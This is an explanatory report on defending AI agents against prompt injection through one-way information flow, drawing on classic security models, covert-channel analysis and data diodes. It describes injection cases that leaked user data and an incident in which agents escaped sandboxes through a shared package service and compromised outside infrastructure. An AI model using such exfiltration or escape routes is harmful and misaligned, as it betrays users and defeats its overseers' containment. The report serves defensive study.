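# Write-only sinks and one-way information flow in AI agent design

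## What a write-only sink is and what it is meant to prevent

A write-only sink is a local destination, with no network connection, that accepts an AI agent's output and returns nothing to the agent. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a mail program, without a person approving each step. Agents read a lot of text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to turn the agent against its user. An agent that can write only to these sinks can still read such text, but it cannot send anything out.

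Suppose an agent prepares a morning briefing for the owner of a small firm. It reads her mailbox and web pages about the companies that have written to her, then saves a summary as a text file in a folder on her laptop. The mailbox and the web pages are its sources, meaning anything an agent reads from. The folder is its only sink, meaning anything an agent writes to. A sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach, blocks everything else, so the agent cannot send mail, fill in a web form or open a connection to a server. The owner later reads the file.

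### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Anyone who knows the owner's email address can send this agent text to read. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. An email might ask the assistant to forward all password-reset messages to an outside address. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the weakness to how language models take input. The user's request, the email and the web page all become one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

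The usual aim of such an attack is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. This is possible when one agent has all three of the capabilities that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A tool provides the last of these if it requests a web address, loads an image or offers the user a link to click, since each can carry data to whoever runs the server. Willison lists cases in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and about a dozen other products since April 2023, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He has little faith in products that try to recognise hostile text instead. Their makers advertise detection rates such as 95%, which he calls a failing grade in web security, since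 an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

Only the route out can be removed from the briefing agent. The mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, so removing either would make the briefing impossible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that for agents in general, restricting the route out is by far the easiest of the three cuts to make without ruining the system's usefulness. He also values a network block because it is deterministic. It works whatever text the model reads, whereas a filter that is itself a language model can be fooled by the same kind of text it is meant to catch. How much usefulness is lost depends on the agent's task, and an agent that has to answer mail cannot do so with its network access blocked.

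*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce limits on it from outside. Computer scientists worked out most of the necessary rules for untrusted programs in the 1970s.

### Labels and the rules for reading and writing

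The rules depend on labels. A label is a mark on data that says who may read it (its confidentiality) or how far a reader can trust it (its integrity). Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave labels a mathematical structure. It consists of a set of security classes, a relation →, where A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕, which gives the class of anything that combines material from A and B. Denning argued for four properties:

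1. The set of classes is finite.
2. The relation → is a partial order. Every class may flow to itself; if A → B and B → C, then A → C; and if A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class.
3. There is a lowest class, which may flow to every other. Public information belongs here.
4. A ⊕ B is the least upper bound of A and B. Both may flow into it, and it may flow into any class that accepts both A and B separately.

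These properties make the classes a lattice, a partial order in which any two classes have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The property that matters most in the rest of this report is transitivity, the requirement that A → B and B → C imply A → C. If a program may copy a secret from one file to a second, and from the second to a third, banning direct copies from the first to the third does not keep the secret out of the third.

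Two small lattices are enough for the briefing agent, and each item gets one label from each. In the confidentiality lattice, public information may flow into private places, but not the reverse. In the integrity lattice, trusted text may flow into untrusted places, but not the reverse.

| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | private | trusted |
| Mailbox | private | untrusted |
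| Web page | public | untrusted |
| Agent's summary | private | untrusted |

The last row combines the three above it using ⊕. Output takes on the label of everything that may have influenced it, which is usually called taint. Ravi Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) explains why the rule must be so broad. Information can pass from every object a process reads to every object it writes, and unless we know what the program does, the only safe assumption is that it does pass. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position on language models, which mix all their inputs, although designers can add machinery that tracks labels more finely inside an agent.

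Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a report for the research organisation MITRE, began the work that turned confidentiality labels into rules for a running machine. Sandhu states the rules compactly. Here λ(s) is the confidentiality label of a running program s, λ(o) is the label of an object o such as a file, and ≥ means "at least as confidential as".

- Simple-security property: s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
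- \*-property (read "star-property"): s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

A program may not read up or write down. Ordinary file permissions do not enforce this, as Sandhu shows with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but keeps it from Harry. Dick edits it with a text editor that Harry gave him, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry can open. Every step is within Dick's permissions. The \*-property stops the copy, because a program running at the secret level cannot write to a file at Harry's lower level. Software like this editor, which looks useful but is secretly hostile, is called a Trojan horse. An agent under prompt injection is much like Dick's editor, except that the hostile instructions arrive in the data while it runs. Veterans of the Multics operating system, writing on Multicians, describe the ban on writing down as a defence against Trojan horses, but say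 that covert channels such as timing can get around it.

Kenneth Biba applied the same idea to integrity, with the directions reversed. Let ω be the integrity label, with trusted above untrusted. Under Biba's rules s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o), and may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o). A program that reads dubious material thus loses the right to alter anything of higher standing. With separate labels for the two concerns, a system can enforce both sets of rules at once:

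- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o) and ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o) and ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Under these rules, the briefing agent must run as private to read the mailbox and as untrusted to read web pages. It may then write only to objects that are themselves private and untrusted, which makes them write-only sinks. The confidentiality half of the rule excludes any address on the public internet. The integrity half excludes a less obvious set of destinations, the local files that other software relies on, such as a settings file or a script that runs when the laptop starts.

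Sinks of this kind long predate AI agents. Sandhu describes a lattice that Steven Lipner designed for commercial data processing, in which every program may append to the audit trail but only system managers may read it. Appending is safer than general write access. The Bell-LaPadula rules let an unclassified program write to a secret file that it cannot read, so the program can damage the file. Some systems therefore restrict programs to writing at their own level. Similarly, if the agent may overwrite existing records in the briefing folder, an injected instruction can destroy them without leaking them.

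### Noninterference

Rules about individual reads and writes are a mechanism that can fail to achieve its purpose. Rushby (1992) observes in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that it is easy to build a system that satisfies the letter of an access rule but is plainly insecure. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined the purpose in *Security Policies and Security Models* as noninterference, which means that nothing one group of users does affects what another group can see. Applied to secrets, it means that changing secret inputs changes nothing an outside observer can see.

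Rushby's version of the definition is the easier one to read. A machine begins in a state s₀ and moves from state to state as it performs actions. Write run(s₀, α) for the state it reaches after a sequence of actions α, and output(s, a) for the result that action a returns in state s. Each action a belongs to a domain, dom(a), which here might be the mailbox, the agent or the outside internet. A policy lists which domains may influence which others. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α all actions by domains that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

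output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The action a is an experiment that a domain performs on the system to determine what has happened. The equation requires the result to be the same as if the forbidden influences had never occurred.

Suppose a client's confidential offer arrives in the mailbox, and the agent reads it and saves a summary. An outsider then looks at a web server's request log. The policy lets neither the mailbox nor the agent influence the outside, so purge removes all three actions. The log is empty with or without them, so the equation holds for this sequence. If the agent also fetches a page from that server, using an address that contains the amount of the offer, the log has an entry in the full run but not in the purged one, and the equation fails. It fails even if the address is ordinary, because the entry would not exist if the agent had not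 fetched the page. Strict noninterference therefore rules out live web browsing by an agent that has read private mail. The agent can still read copies of pages that someone else fetched earlier for reasons unrelated to the mail.

The definition covers every possible sequence of actions, so testing one sequence proves little. Goguen and Meseguer found conditions on single steps that together guarantee that the definition holds, a result known as the unwinding theorem. Rushby's version has three conditions, which an engineer can check one operation at a time. First, a domain's outputs must depend only on its own view of the state. Second, if two states are the same in a domain's view, they must still be the same in that view after the same action is applied to both. Third, an action by one domain must not change the view of any domain it is not allowed to influence.

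The owner will sometimes want to send a summary to a colleague. This requires a release step, in which a person or trusted program moves an agent's output to a place the agent could not reach. Rushby draws policies as directed graphs and represents such a step by a separate domain, the downgrader. Top-secret material may flow to the downgrader, and from there to the confidential level, but never straight from top secret to confidential. Permission to flow is then no longer transitive, so the simple purge function would wrongly delete top-secret actions whose effects had travelled legitimately through the downgrader. Rushby adopts Haigh and Young's remedy, which is to examine everything that happens after an action and permit its influence only where the downgrader has acted in between.

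### Three conditions

For the briefing agent, keeping secrets in comes down to three conditions:

1. **Inbound condition.** The path that brings data to the agent carries nothing out.
2. **Locality condition.** Every permitted sink is local.
3. **Reader condition.** Nothing that later reads a sink both trusts it and has network access or authority.

The inbound condition fails whenever the agent chooses what to request from a live server, because its choice sends information to that server. For example, a search query or web address can contain a sentence copied from an email.

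A sink that seems local can still send data over the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains but ran a simple network diagnostic without asking. The diagnostic first looks up a server's name, and that lookup was enough to carry secrets out. A screen is a local sink only if drawing on it causes no network traffic. The same paper describes an attack in which ChatGPT's Mac app leaked a user's conversation by drawing an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation.

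The Mac attack also shows why nothing may return from the sink to the agent. The hostile instructions were stored in the app's "Memories", the facts that ChatGPT keeps about its user, so they affected every later conversation. Because the agent reads that store back, anything an attacker gets into it becomes a new source of untrusted input.

The reader condition depends on two terms, trust and authority. A reader trusts a file if it runs, follows or passes on the file without an independent check. Authority is the power to make changes that matter, such as installing software or paying a bill. A plain text viewer with no network connection meets the condition, but a second agent that takes the summary as its instructions and can send mail does not.

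The owner has both network access and authority, so the check is the only safeguard in her case. The Bell-LaPadula model applies the \*-property to programs but exempts people because, as Sandhu explains, it trusts them not to leak. Someone with a secret clearance may write an unclassified document, on the assumption that they will put nothing secret in it. That assumption is about people writing their own text. An owner who pastes an agent's summary into an email is forwarding words she did not write, so the exemption is justified only as far as she has read them.

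### A file-sync program breaks the design

Suppose now that the agent reads stored copies of web pages and writes only to its briefing folder. Suppose also that the laptop runs a file-sync program that copies chosen folders, including this one, to an online storage service. The flows form a directed graph with six nodes and five edges.

| Edge | What moves | Do the agent's rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
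| web page → agent | stored page text | yes |
| mailbox → agent | emails | yes |
| agent → folder | the summary | yes |
| folder → sync program | every file in the folder | no |
| sync program → internet | the same files | no |

We can find where the mailbox's contents can end up by starting with the mailbox and repeatedly adding every node that an edge leads to from a node we already have. Let Rₙ be the set of nodes reachable from the mailbox in at most n steps.

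- R₀ = {mailbox}
- R₁ = {mailbox, agent}
- R₂ = {mailbox, agent, folder}
- R₃ = {mailbox, agent, folder, sync program}
- R₄ = {mailbox, agent, folder, sync program, internet}

Without the sync program, the process stops at R₂ and the internet is out of reach. With it, private mail can leave the laptop. A hostile web page can also reach the agent, so its author can influence which parts of the mail go into the file. The agent has still followed every rule, and a complete log of its behaviour would contain only permitted reads and one permitted write. The reader condition has failed, because the sync program has network access and uploads whatever is put in the folder.

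Denning identified this gap in 1976, noting that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths that existing permissions create between objects. Labeling every program would have exposed the gap. The sync program must run at the private level or higher to read the folder, but at the public level or lower to write to the internet. No label meets both requirements, so enforcing the Bell-LaPadula rules across the whole laptop would block the program, while enforcing them only on the agent does not.

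Goguen and Meseguer objected to this kind of analysis because following every potential flow to its end produces many cases that cannot actually occur, all of which someone must then examine. The sync program may send files only to the owner's own account, which no one else can open. In that case, data has left the laptop but has not been exfiltrated. A finer graph would split the internet node into the owner's account and everyone else, with an edge between them if she has shared the folder or created a public link. The secrecy of her mail would then depend on a sharing setting outside the agent's sandbox, which she may have chosen years earlier for other reasons. A person who could see only file names or upload times would still learn something. Denning called this implicit flow. When a program acts or refrains from acting according to a secret, the absence of the action also carries information.

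The owner can repair the design by removing the briefing folder from the sync program's list. This deletes the edge from the folder to the sync program and shrinks the reachable set back to R₂, but she loses the backup and can no longer read the briefing on her phone. She can keep both by adding a release step, in which she reads each summary and moves it to a synced folder herself. She would have to do this every morning, and the protection would depend on how carefully she reads.

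A permitted intermediary has caused this failure on a much larger scale. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents were working in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's own safeguards switched off. The sandboxes restricted direct connections but allowed access to a shared service that supplied software packages and could make outbound requests for the agents. The agents used this service to reach the internet, and used its shared storage to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They went on to compromise infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The package service had the same position in the graph as the sync program, but it sent requests when the agents prompted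 it, while a sync program uploads automatically.

The paper concludes that the enclosure had left out shared services and indirect paths, and the facts it reports fit that reading. This is narrower than the conclusion some people draw from such incidents, that no enclosure will hold a capable model. The paper also acknowledges that a complete enclosure is difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large general-purpose services.

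### Secret output can still be false

If all three conditions hold, the owner's mail stays on her laptop, but the summary may still be wrong. A web page could instruct the agent to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent could write this into the briefing without breaking any rule. The policy in the noninterference example forbids the mailbox and the agent from influencing the outside world, but it allows web pages to influence the agent and the agent to influence the folder. It has to allow this because an agent that its sources could not influence would have nothing to summarise.

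OpenAI acknowledges the same limit for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests. Its help page, which Willison quotes, warns that an injection in a cached web page or an uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". The injected text might also make the agent omit something, such as a bank's warning about a suspicious login. The design doesn't ensure that the briefing appears at all, either. Sandhu calls the connection between information flow and availability tenuous at best, and an instruction to save an empty file satisfies every confidentiality rule in the model.

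Biba's rules do at least correctly label the summary as untrusted. The owner therefore needs to confirm the new account number with the supplier by telephone before she pays. If she doesn't, she can lose the money even if no private email leaves the laptop.

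## Confining a program that may read everything: Lampson's problem and HiStar's virus scanner

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a situation much like the briefing agent's. A customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson called a service, on private data. A tax calculator, for example, has to see its user's income. Operating systems of the time could already stop such a program from opening files the customer had not given it. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing the income figures to its owner, and named this the confinement problem.

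A service can harm its customer by doing its job badly or by leaking data. Lampson thought only leaks had much hope of a technical remedy. Leaks are also harder to notice because they usually leave no sign, whereas bad work produces wrong output that the customer can complain about. Confinement as he defined it guarantees only that a program cannot leak, and a program that works without confinement may fail under it.

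### Seven leaks and three kinds of channel

Lampson listed the ways out that he could think of:

1. The service remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next runs it.
2. It writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
3. It writes a temporary file and gives its owner access before the file disappears.
4. It sends a message to another program that its owner controls.
5. It encodes the data in the bill for its use, which its owner has to see.
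6. It opens and closes files that its owner can also open. Many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another reads it, so the owner can detect what the service is doing.
7. It varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running alongside observes the changes in speed.

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, which exists to carry information to the owner but can carry more than it should. The changes in speed are a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for communication. The other five leaks use storage channels, meaning anything the operating system stores that the service can alter and an unconfined program can read.

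The sixth leak matters most for an agent that may "only read", because the service needs no write permission to leak information this way. Opening a file for reading changes the file's status, which someone else can see. Lampson's remedy was to let the service continue with a private copy whenever another program wants to write to the original, so that the other program cannot detect that the file was being read.

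Lampson's first rule for confinement is that a confined program must keep nothing from one run to the next. Total isolation, in which the program never calls any other program, would then be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even asking the operating system to read a file is a call. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either confined or trusted. The operating system has to be trusted, and it must block every storage channel itself.

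Two more rules, masking and enforcement, deal with the bill and the machine's speed. Masking requires that the customer determine what goes into these channels. If the customer works out the bill in advance from a published price list, as with a purchase order, the service can't encode data in it. Enforcement requires the operating system to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson expected this to take substantial resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data, which would take fewer. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

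### A virus scanner that can report only to its user

In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006), Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues presented an operating system built to confine programs of this kind. Their main example was ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. A scanner has to read all of a user's files, including private ones, and it needs a network connection to get frequent updates. ClamAV had more than 40,000 lines of code, too many to audit by hand after every update. A flaw in another scanner, Norton's, had recently exposed millions of computers to remote attack.

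ClamAV keeps its updating program separate from the scanner, but on Linux this does not help much. A hostile scanner could open a network connection, get a mail program to send the data, or leave the data in a shared temporary folder for the updating program to collect. In HiStar, every other program must act through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which blocks all three routes with a single comparison of labels.

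A HiStar label assigns a number to each of many categories. Any program can create a category, and then owns it. The default number is 1. A 3 in some category means that other programs cannot read the object by default, and a 0 means that they cannot modify it. A star (⋆) marks ownership, which lets a program ignore that category when it reads or writes. For labels without stars, information may flow from an object labelled L₁ to one labelled L₂ only if

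L₁(c) ≤ L₂(c) for every category c.

This applies the two Bell-LaPadula rules to any number of categories at once. In Zeldovich and colleagues' example, a user named Bob has two categories for his files, b_r to restrict reading and b_w to restrict writing. A 110-line program called wrap creates a third category, v, makes a private temporary folder, and starts the scanner at level 3 in v. In each label below, the number after the last comma is the default level for every category the label doesn't list.

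| Component | Label | Can the scanner write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and its helper programs | {b_r ⋆, v 3, 1} | – |
| Private temporary folder | {b_r 3, v 3, 1} | yes |
| Bob's files | {b_r 3, b_w 0, 1} | no |
| Virus database | {1} | no |
| Updating program | {1} | no |
| Network | {1} | no |
| Bob's terminal | {1} | only through wrap |
| wrap | {b_r ⋆, v ⋆, 1} | yes, since wrap owns v |

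Suppose the scanner opens Bob's tax return. It owns b_r, so that category does not stop it. In b_w the file has 0 and the scanner 1, and in v the file has 1 and the scanner 3. Information may flow from the lower number to the higher, so the kernel allows the read. If the scanner then tries to send the contents over the network, the kernel refuses because the scanner has 3 in v and the network has 1. The scanner cannot alter the tax return either, because its number is higher than the file's in both v and b_w. Nor can it lower its own number in v, because that requires owning the category, and only wrap does.

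The updating program can fetch new virus definitions and write them to the database, but its number in b_r is 1, too low to read Bob's files, which have a 3. HiStar lets a program raise its own number to read more, up to a limit called its clearance. The updating program's clearance is 2, so it can never read the files. Even if an update replaced all of ClamAV with hostile code, that code would run under the label that wrap gives it and could not export what it read.

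Data therefore flows one way from the internet to the scanner, through the updating program and then the database. HiStar also partly closes the gap that Lampson's sixth leak exposed. Unlike Unix, it does not record when a program last read a file, because Zeldovich and colleagues found that accurate access times often conflict with information flow control.

Output leaves through wrap, which reads the scanner's result and displays it on Bob's terminal. The terminal is an early write-only sink for untrusted software, and wrap performs the release step. The scanner can read back what it writes to the temporary folder, so that folder is not a write-only sink. Wrap creates a new category for each run, so by default a later scan cannot read what an earlier one left there. This meets Lampson's requirement that a confined program have no memory.

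The terminal and the network have the same label in this example. Once wrap has removed the taint from a result, the kernel allows it to go to either one, and only wrap's code ensures that it goes to the screen. Bob's privacy therefore depends on 110 lines of wrap and about 15,000 lines of kernel, which is still much less code to check than ClamAV and everything it calls. It also depends on what Bob does with the scanner's reports, since a hostile scanner could hide data in one that he later sends to the vendor's support desk.

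Confining the scanner prevents very little useful work. Zeldovich and colleagues found that scanning a 100-megabyte file took 18.7 seconds on HiStar, with or without wrap, and the same time on Linux. Some other jobs were slower on HiStar, including compiling its kernel, which took 6.2 seconds compared with 4.7 on Linux. The labels prevent the scanner from deleting or repairing an infected file, so Bob has to act on its report himself, and that report, like the briefing, can still be false.

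### What HiStar left open

The kernel compares labels whenever one program reads or writes something that another can reach. A program can also affect others without such reads or writes, by using the processor heavily enough to slow them down. This is Lampson's seventh leak, and Zeldovich and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to stop it. They expected it to become more practical to exploit, because many network services have to respond quickly and an outsider can measure their delays.

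HiStar's designers narrowed several other channels. Disk quotas stop a program from signalling by filling the disk. The kernel encrypts the counter it uses to name new categories, so a program cannot tell from the names how many categories others have created. HiStar normally lets a confined program reveal a few facts that Unix software expects to know, such as that it is about to exit, but wrap withholds that permission from the scanner. It also stops the scanner after a set time.

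The time limit caps how much data can leak through the timing channel in one run, though it does not close the channel. If the channel carries C bits per second and the scan may last T seconds, at most C × T bits can leak. At 1 bit per second, an 18.7-second scan could leak no more than 18 complete bits. The cap applies to each run separately, so the total leaked can keep growing if a user scans every day.

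### Finding the channels

Someone has to know that a channel exists before they can calculate such a limit. Richard Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) set out a systematic way to search for covert channels. Earlier searches had mostly been informal or tied to one specification language. Kemmerer also used "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson, to include hidden uses of storage as well as timing, and most later writers followed him.

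The analyst lists every attribute of every resource that programs share, such as a file's contents or whether it is locked, and every operation that programs can perform. Each cell of the resulting matrix records whether an operation reads the attribute (R), modifies it (M) or both. Kemmerer demonstrated this on a toy file system in which a program must lock a file before writing to it. Part of the matrix looks like this:

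| Attribute | Write file | Lock file | Open file | Ask whether file is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File's contents | M | | | |
| Whether it is locked | R | R, M | R | R |
| Who has it open | | R | R, M | |

Ordinary access rules already govern a file's contents. The second row is more suspicious because one program can change the lock and another can detect the change. Kemmerer gives four minimum conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must both have access to the attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to start communicating and stay synchronized. The matrix shows whether the first three conditions hold. The analyst has to judge the fourth, which Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight into the system. For a timing channel, both sides also need a clock, and the sender must be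 able to change how long the receiver waits.

Some influence is indirect. If a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users, anyone who reads the list may learn something about the passwords. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to every operation that reads the list, and repeats this throughout the matrix. The process is similar to following the edges from the mailbox to the sync program.

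Many of the entries are harmless. The two programs may already have permission to communicate, or the sender and receiver may be the same program. In other cases, the conditions that would open the channel never arise. Kemmerer claimed that his method increases confidence but does not guarantee that an analyst finds everything. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for US government evaluators and their suppliers, compares a matrix built from the reference manuals for Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one shared variable and a third for another.

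The matrix is still taught. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2026) list it alongside noninterference and other forms of flow analysis. The steps they give are to determine whether each channel exists and how fast it carries information, then to eliminate it or, if that isn't possible, slow it down as much as possible.

### Measuring and slowing them

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information. The National Computer Security Center's guide recommends a method by Jonathan Millen, based on Claude Shannon's information theory. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t seconds to send. The capacity in bits per second is

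C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t → ∞.

In the simplest case, a 0 always takes a seconds to send and a 1 takes b seconds. Every message begins with one or the other, so the number of messages that take t seconds is N(t) = N(t − a) + N(t − b). N(t) then grows in proportion to xᵗ, where x⁻ᵃ + x⁻ᵇ = 1, and the capacity is log₂ x bits per second. If both symbols take 0.02 seconds, x⁻⁰·⁰² is one half and the capacity is 50 bits per second. Millen's full method also allows the time for each symbol to depend on the previous one. Applied to Secure Xenix on an IBM personal computer of the period, it gave 47.6 bits per second for a channel through a shared table of files and less than 1 bit per second for a channel through directories.

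These figures assume that nothing else is running. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by as much as 75 per cent, but the guide tells evaluators to ignore this reduction, since nobody can count on the machine being busy. Evaluators also have to consider whether a sender could use several channels at once.

Removing the shared resource eliminates a channel completely. For instance, a system might give each security level a fixed share of memory, but then the other levels can't use memory that one level leaves idle. Adding random noise often has less overhead. Many systems numbered new processes in sequence, which created a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Random numbering cut this to a negligible rate with almost no overhead. HiStar's encrypted category names work in a similar way. "Fuzzy time" blurs the clocks that programs can read, and slowed a VAX computer by 5 to 6 per cent.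 The NRL Pump, a device for one-way network links, also randomises timing.

Designers can also add delays. The guide suggests placing them where a program receives an error because a resource has run out, since legitimate programs seldom run into such errors. The last resort is to record suspicious operations and hope the record deters people. But an auditor often cannot tell covert signalling from normal work, and cannot read the leaked data if the sender encrypted it first.

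### The thresholds of 1985

The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book and reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*, include guidelines for how fast a covert channel may leak data. Any rate above 100 bits per second counts as high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal could print it. Rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

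These figures do not account for what the secret is. Leaking a secret of n bits through a channel of C bits per second takes n / C seconds. The table applies this formula to a 256-bit encryption key, a satellite image of 512 by 512 pixels at 8 bits each, and a mailbox of one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits.

| Channel rate | 256-bit key | Satellite image | One-gigabyte mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 5.8 hours | 2.5 years |
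| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 24 days | 254 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | 42 minutes 40 seconds | 243 days | 2,535 years |

At the rate that the Orange Book calls acceptable, leaking the whole mailbox would take longer than its owner will live, but leaking the key would take about four minutes. At the lower rate where auditing begins, the key would still take only about 43 minutes. Some valuable secrets are much shorter, such as a six-digit login code, which contains about 20 bits. A channel of 1 bit per second could leak one from the briefing agent's mailbox in 20 seconds, well before most such codes expire. To receive it, an attacker would still need either a program on the laptop or a service visible from outside whose speed the agent could affect.

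The National Computer Security Center made the same objection to the Orange Book's thresholds in 1993. Its guide describes a system that holds up to 10,000 satellite images and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the Orange Book calls "high". An hour of leaking would release about 18 images, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and the guide calls the threat negligible. Its second example is a system that generates 64-bit keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that fail only under a high continuous rate. It also challenges the use of Shannon capacity as the standard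 measure.

The Orange Book no longer has official force. The US standards institute NIST, in its catalogue entry for the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), lists it as withdrawn on 1 January 2000 and kept only for historical purposes. The arithmetic still holds, so a rate limit protects bulk data far better than short secrets. If a key expires, a designer can calculate the rate limit from the key's lifetime. A 256-bit key valid for eight hours needs a channel slower than about 0.009 bits per second. If a key stays valid for years, slowing the channel only postpones the loss, and it is safer to keep the key away from the untrusted program altogether. Bob could do this on HiStar by giving his key file a separate read category and starting wrap without ownership of that category. The scanner could not then open the file, so the file would not be checked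 for viruses.

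## One-way hardware: data diodes and the NRL Pump

HiStar's kernel enforces one-way flow in software. A data diode is hardware that lets data cross a link in only one direction, so the direction of flow does not depend on software. It is also called a unidirectional security gateway (OT Security Notes, *Data Diodes*, 2026).

An optical data diode is a fibre link with only a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the receiving end, whereas a normal link has both at each end. Even someone who took over the software on both sides could not send anything back through the fibre, because the receiving end has no hardware that can put light into it. A firewall, by contrast, uses rules to decide which connections to allow, and an allowed connection usually carries data both ways.

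The guarantee covers only that link. Data can still return through a forgotten cable between the two networks or on USB sticks that staff carry between them.

### Inward and outward diodes

An inward diode protects secrets. A military network can receive weather reports, email and software from the internet, but nothing on it can leave through the diode. The diode enforces the Bell-LaPadula ban on writing down for the whole network.

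An outward diode protects a system from outside commands. A power plant can send temperature readings to the company's office, but neither the office staff nor an intruder in the office's computers can send a command back. The diode enforces Biba's integrity rules rather than Bell-LaPadula's confidentiality rules, because it protects the plant from tampering and the readings need not be secret. In 2013, a working group led by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, said that only one-way technology, not a firewall, may connect the most critical industrial networks, such as those for railway switching, to less critical ones.

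*Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2015) recommends diodes for copying data, monitoring, managing remote backups and installing patches, but does not consider them a direct replacement for firewalls. Patches travel into the plant and monitoring data travels out, so a plant with a diode for each has a two-way connection. An attacker could then hide instructions in a patch and watch the monitoring data for their effect. The Singapore company ST Engineering uses several diodes in one gateway to carry two-way web traffic.

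The briefing agent needs an inward diode. An outward one would let the agent send her mail anywhere but stop new mail from reaching it.

### The cost of having no acknowledgements

Most network software relies on replies. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender repeats anything that goes unacknowledged. The receiver can also signal the sender to slow down. A diode blocks both kinds of message. If the receiving computer falls behind and runs out of memory, it drops packets and the sender cannot detect the loss. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, 2017), slides from a talk first given in 1997, gives this lack of reliability as the problem with a one-way fibre link.

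The simplest remedy is to send everything more than once. If each packet has a probability p of being lost, and the sender transmits k copies of each, a file of N packets arrives complete with probability

(1 − pᵏ)ᴺ.

Error-correcting codes achieve more with less traffic. For every ten packets, the sender can add an eleventh that combines them bit by bit, so the receiver can reconstruct any one missing packet from the other ten. More elaborate codes add two check packets and can recover any two missing packets. The table assumes a file of 10,000 packets and a loss rate of 1 in 1,000.

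| Method | Extra traffic | Chance that the whole file arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | none | 0.005% |
| Send every packet twice | 100% | 99.0% |
| One check packet for every ten | 10% | 94.7% |
| Two check packets for every ten | 20% | 99.98% |

These figures also assume that losses are independent. In practice an overloaded receiver drops many packets in a row, which could include both copies of one packet or most of a group of ten. Senders can reduce this risk by spreading each group over time and by transmitting well below the link's top speed. If packets are numbered, the receiver can detect a gap, but to fill it someone has to ask the sending side for a repeat, perhaps by telephone, and that request carries information out of the protected network.

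Software that expects a two-way connection needs a proxy, a program that stands in for the other party, on each side of the diode. The sending proxy accepts the connection as if it were the destination and acknowledges each packet. It forwards the data through the diode to the receiving proxy, which opens a separate connection to the real destination. The acknowledgement that the sending application receives therefore shows only that the nearby proxy has the data. If the receiving proxy's disk is full, the application will still record the transfer as successful. This arrangement suits file transfers, incoming email and logs, but it cannot support web browsing or database searches, which need a reply.

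### Why acknowledgements leak

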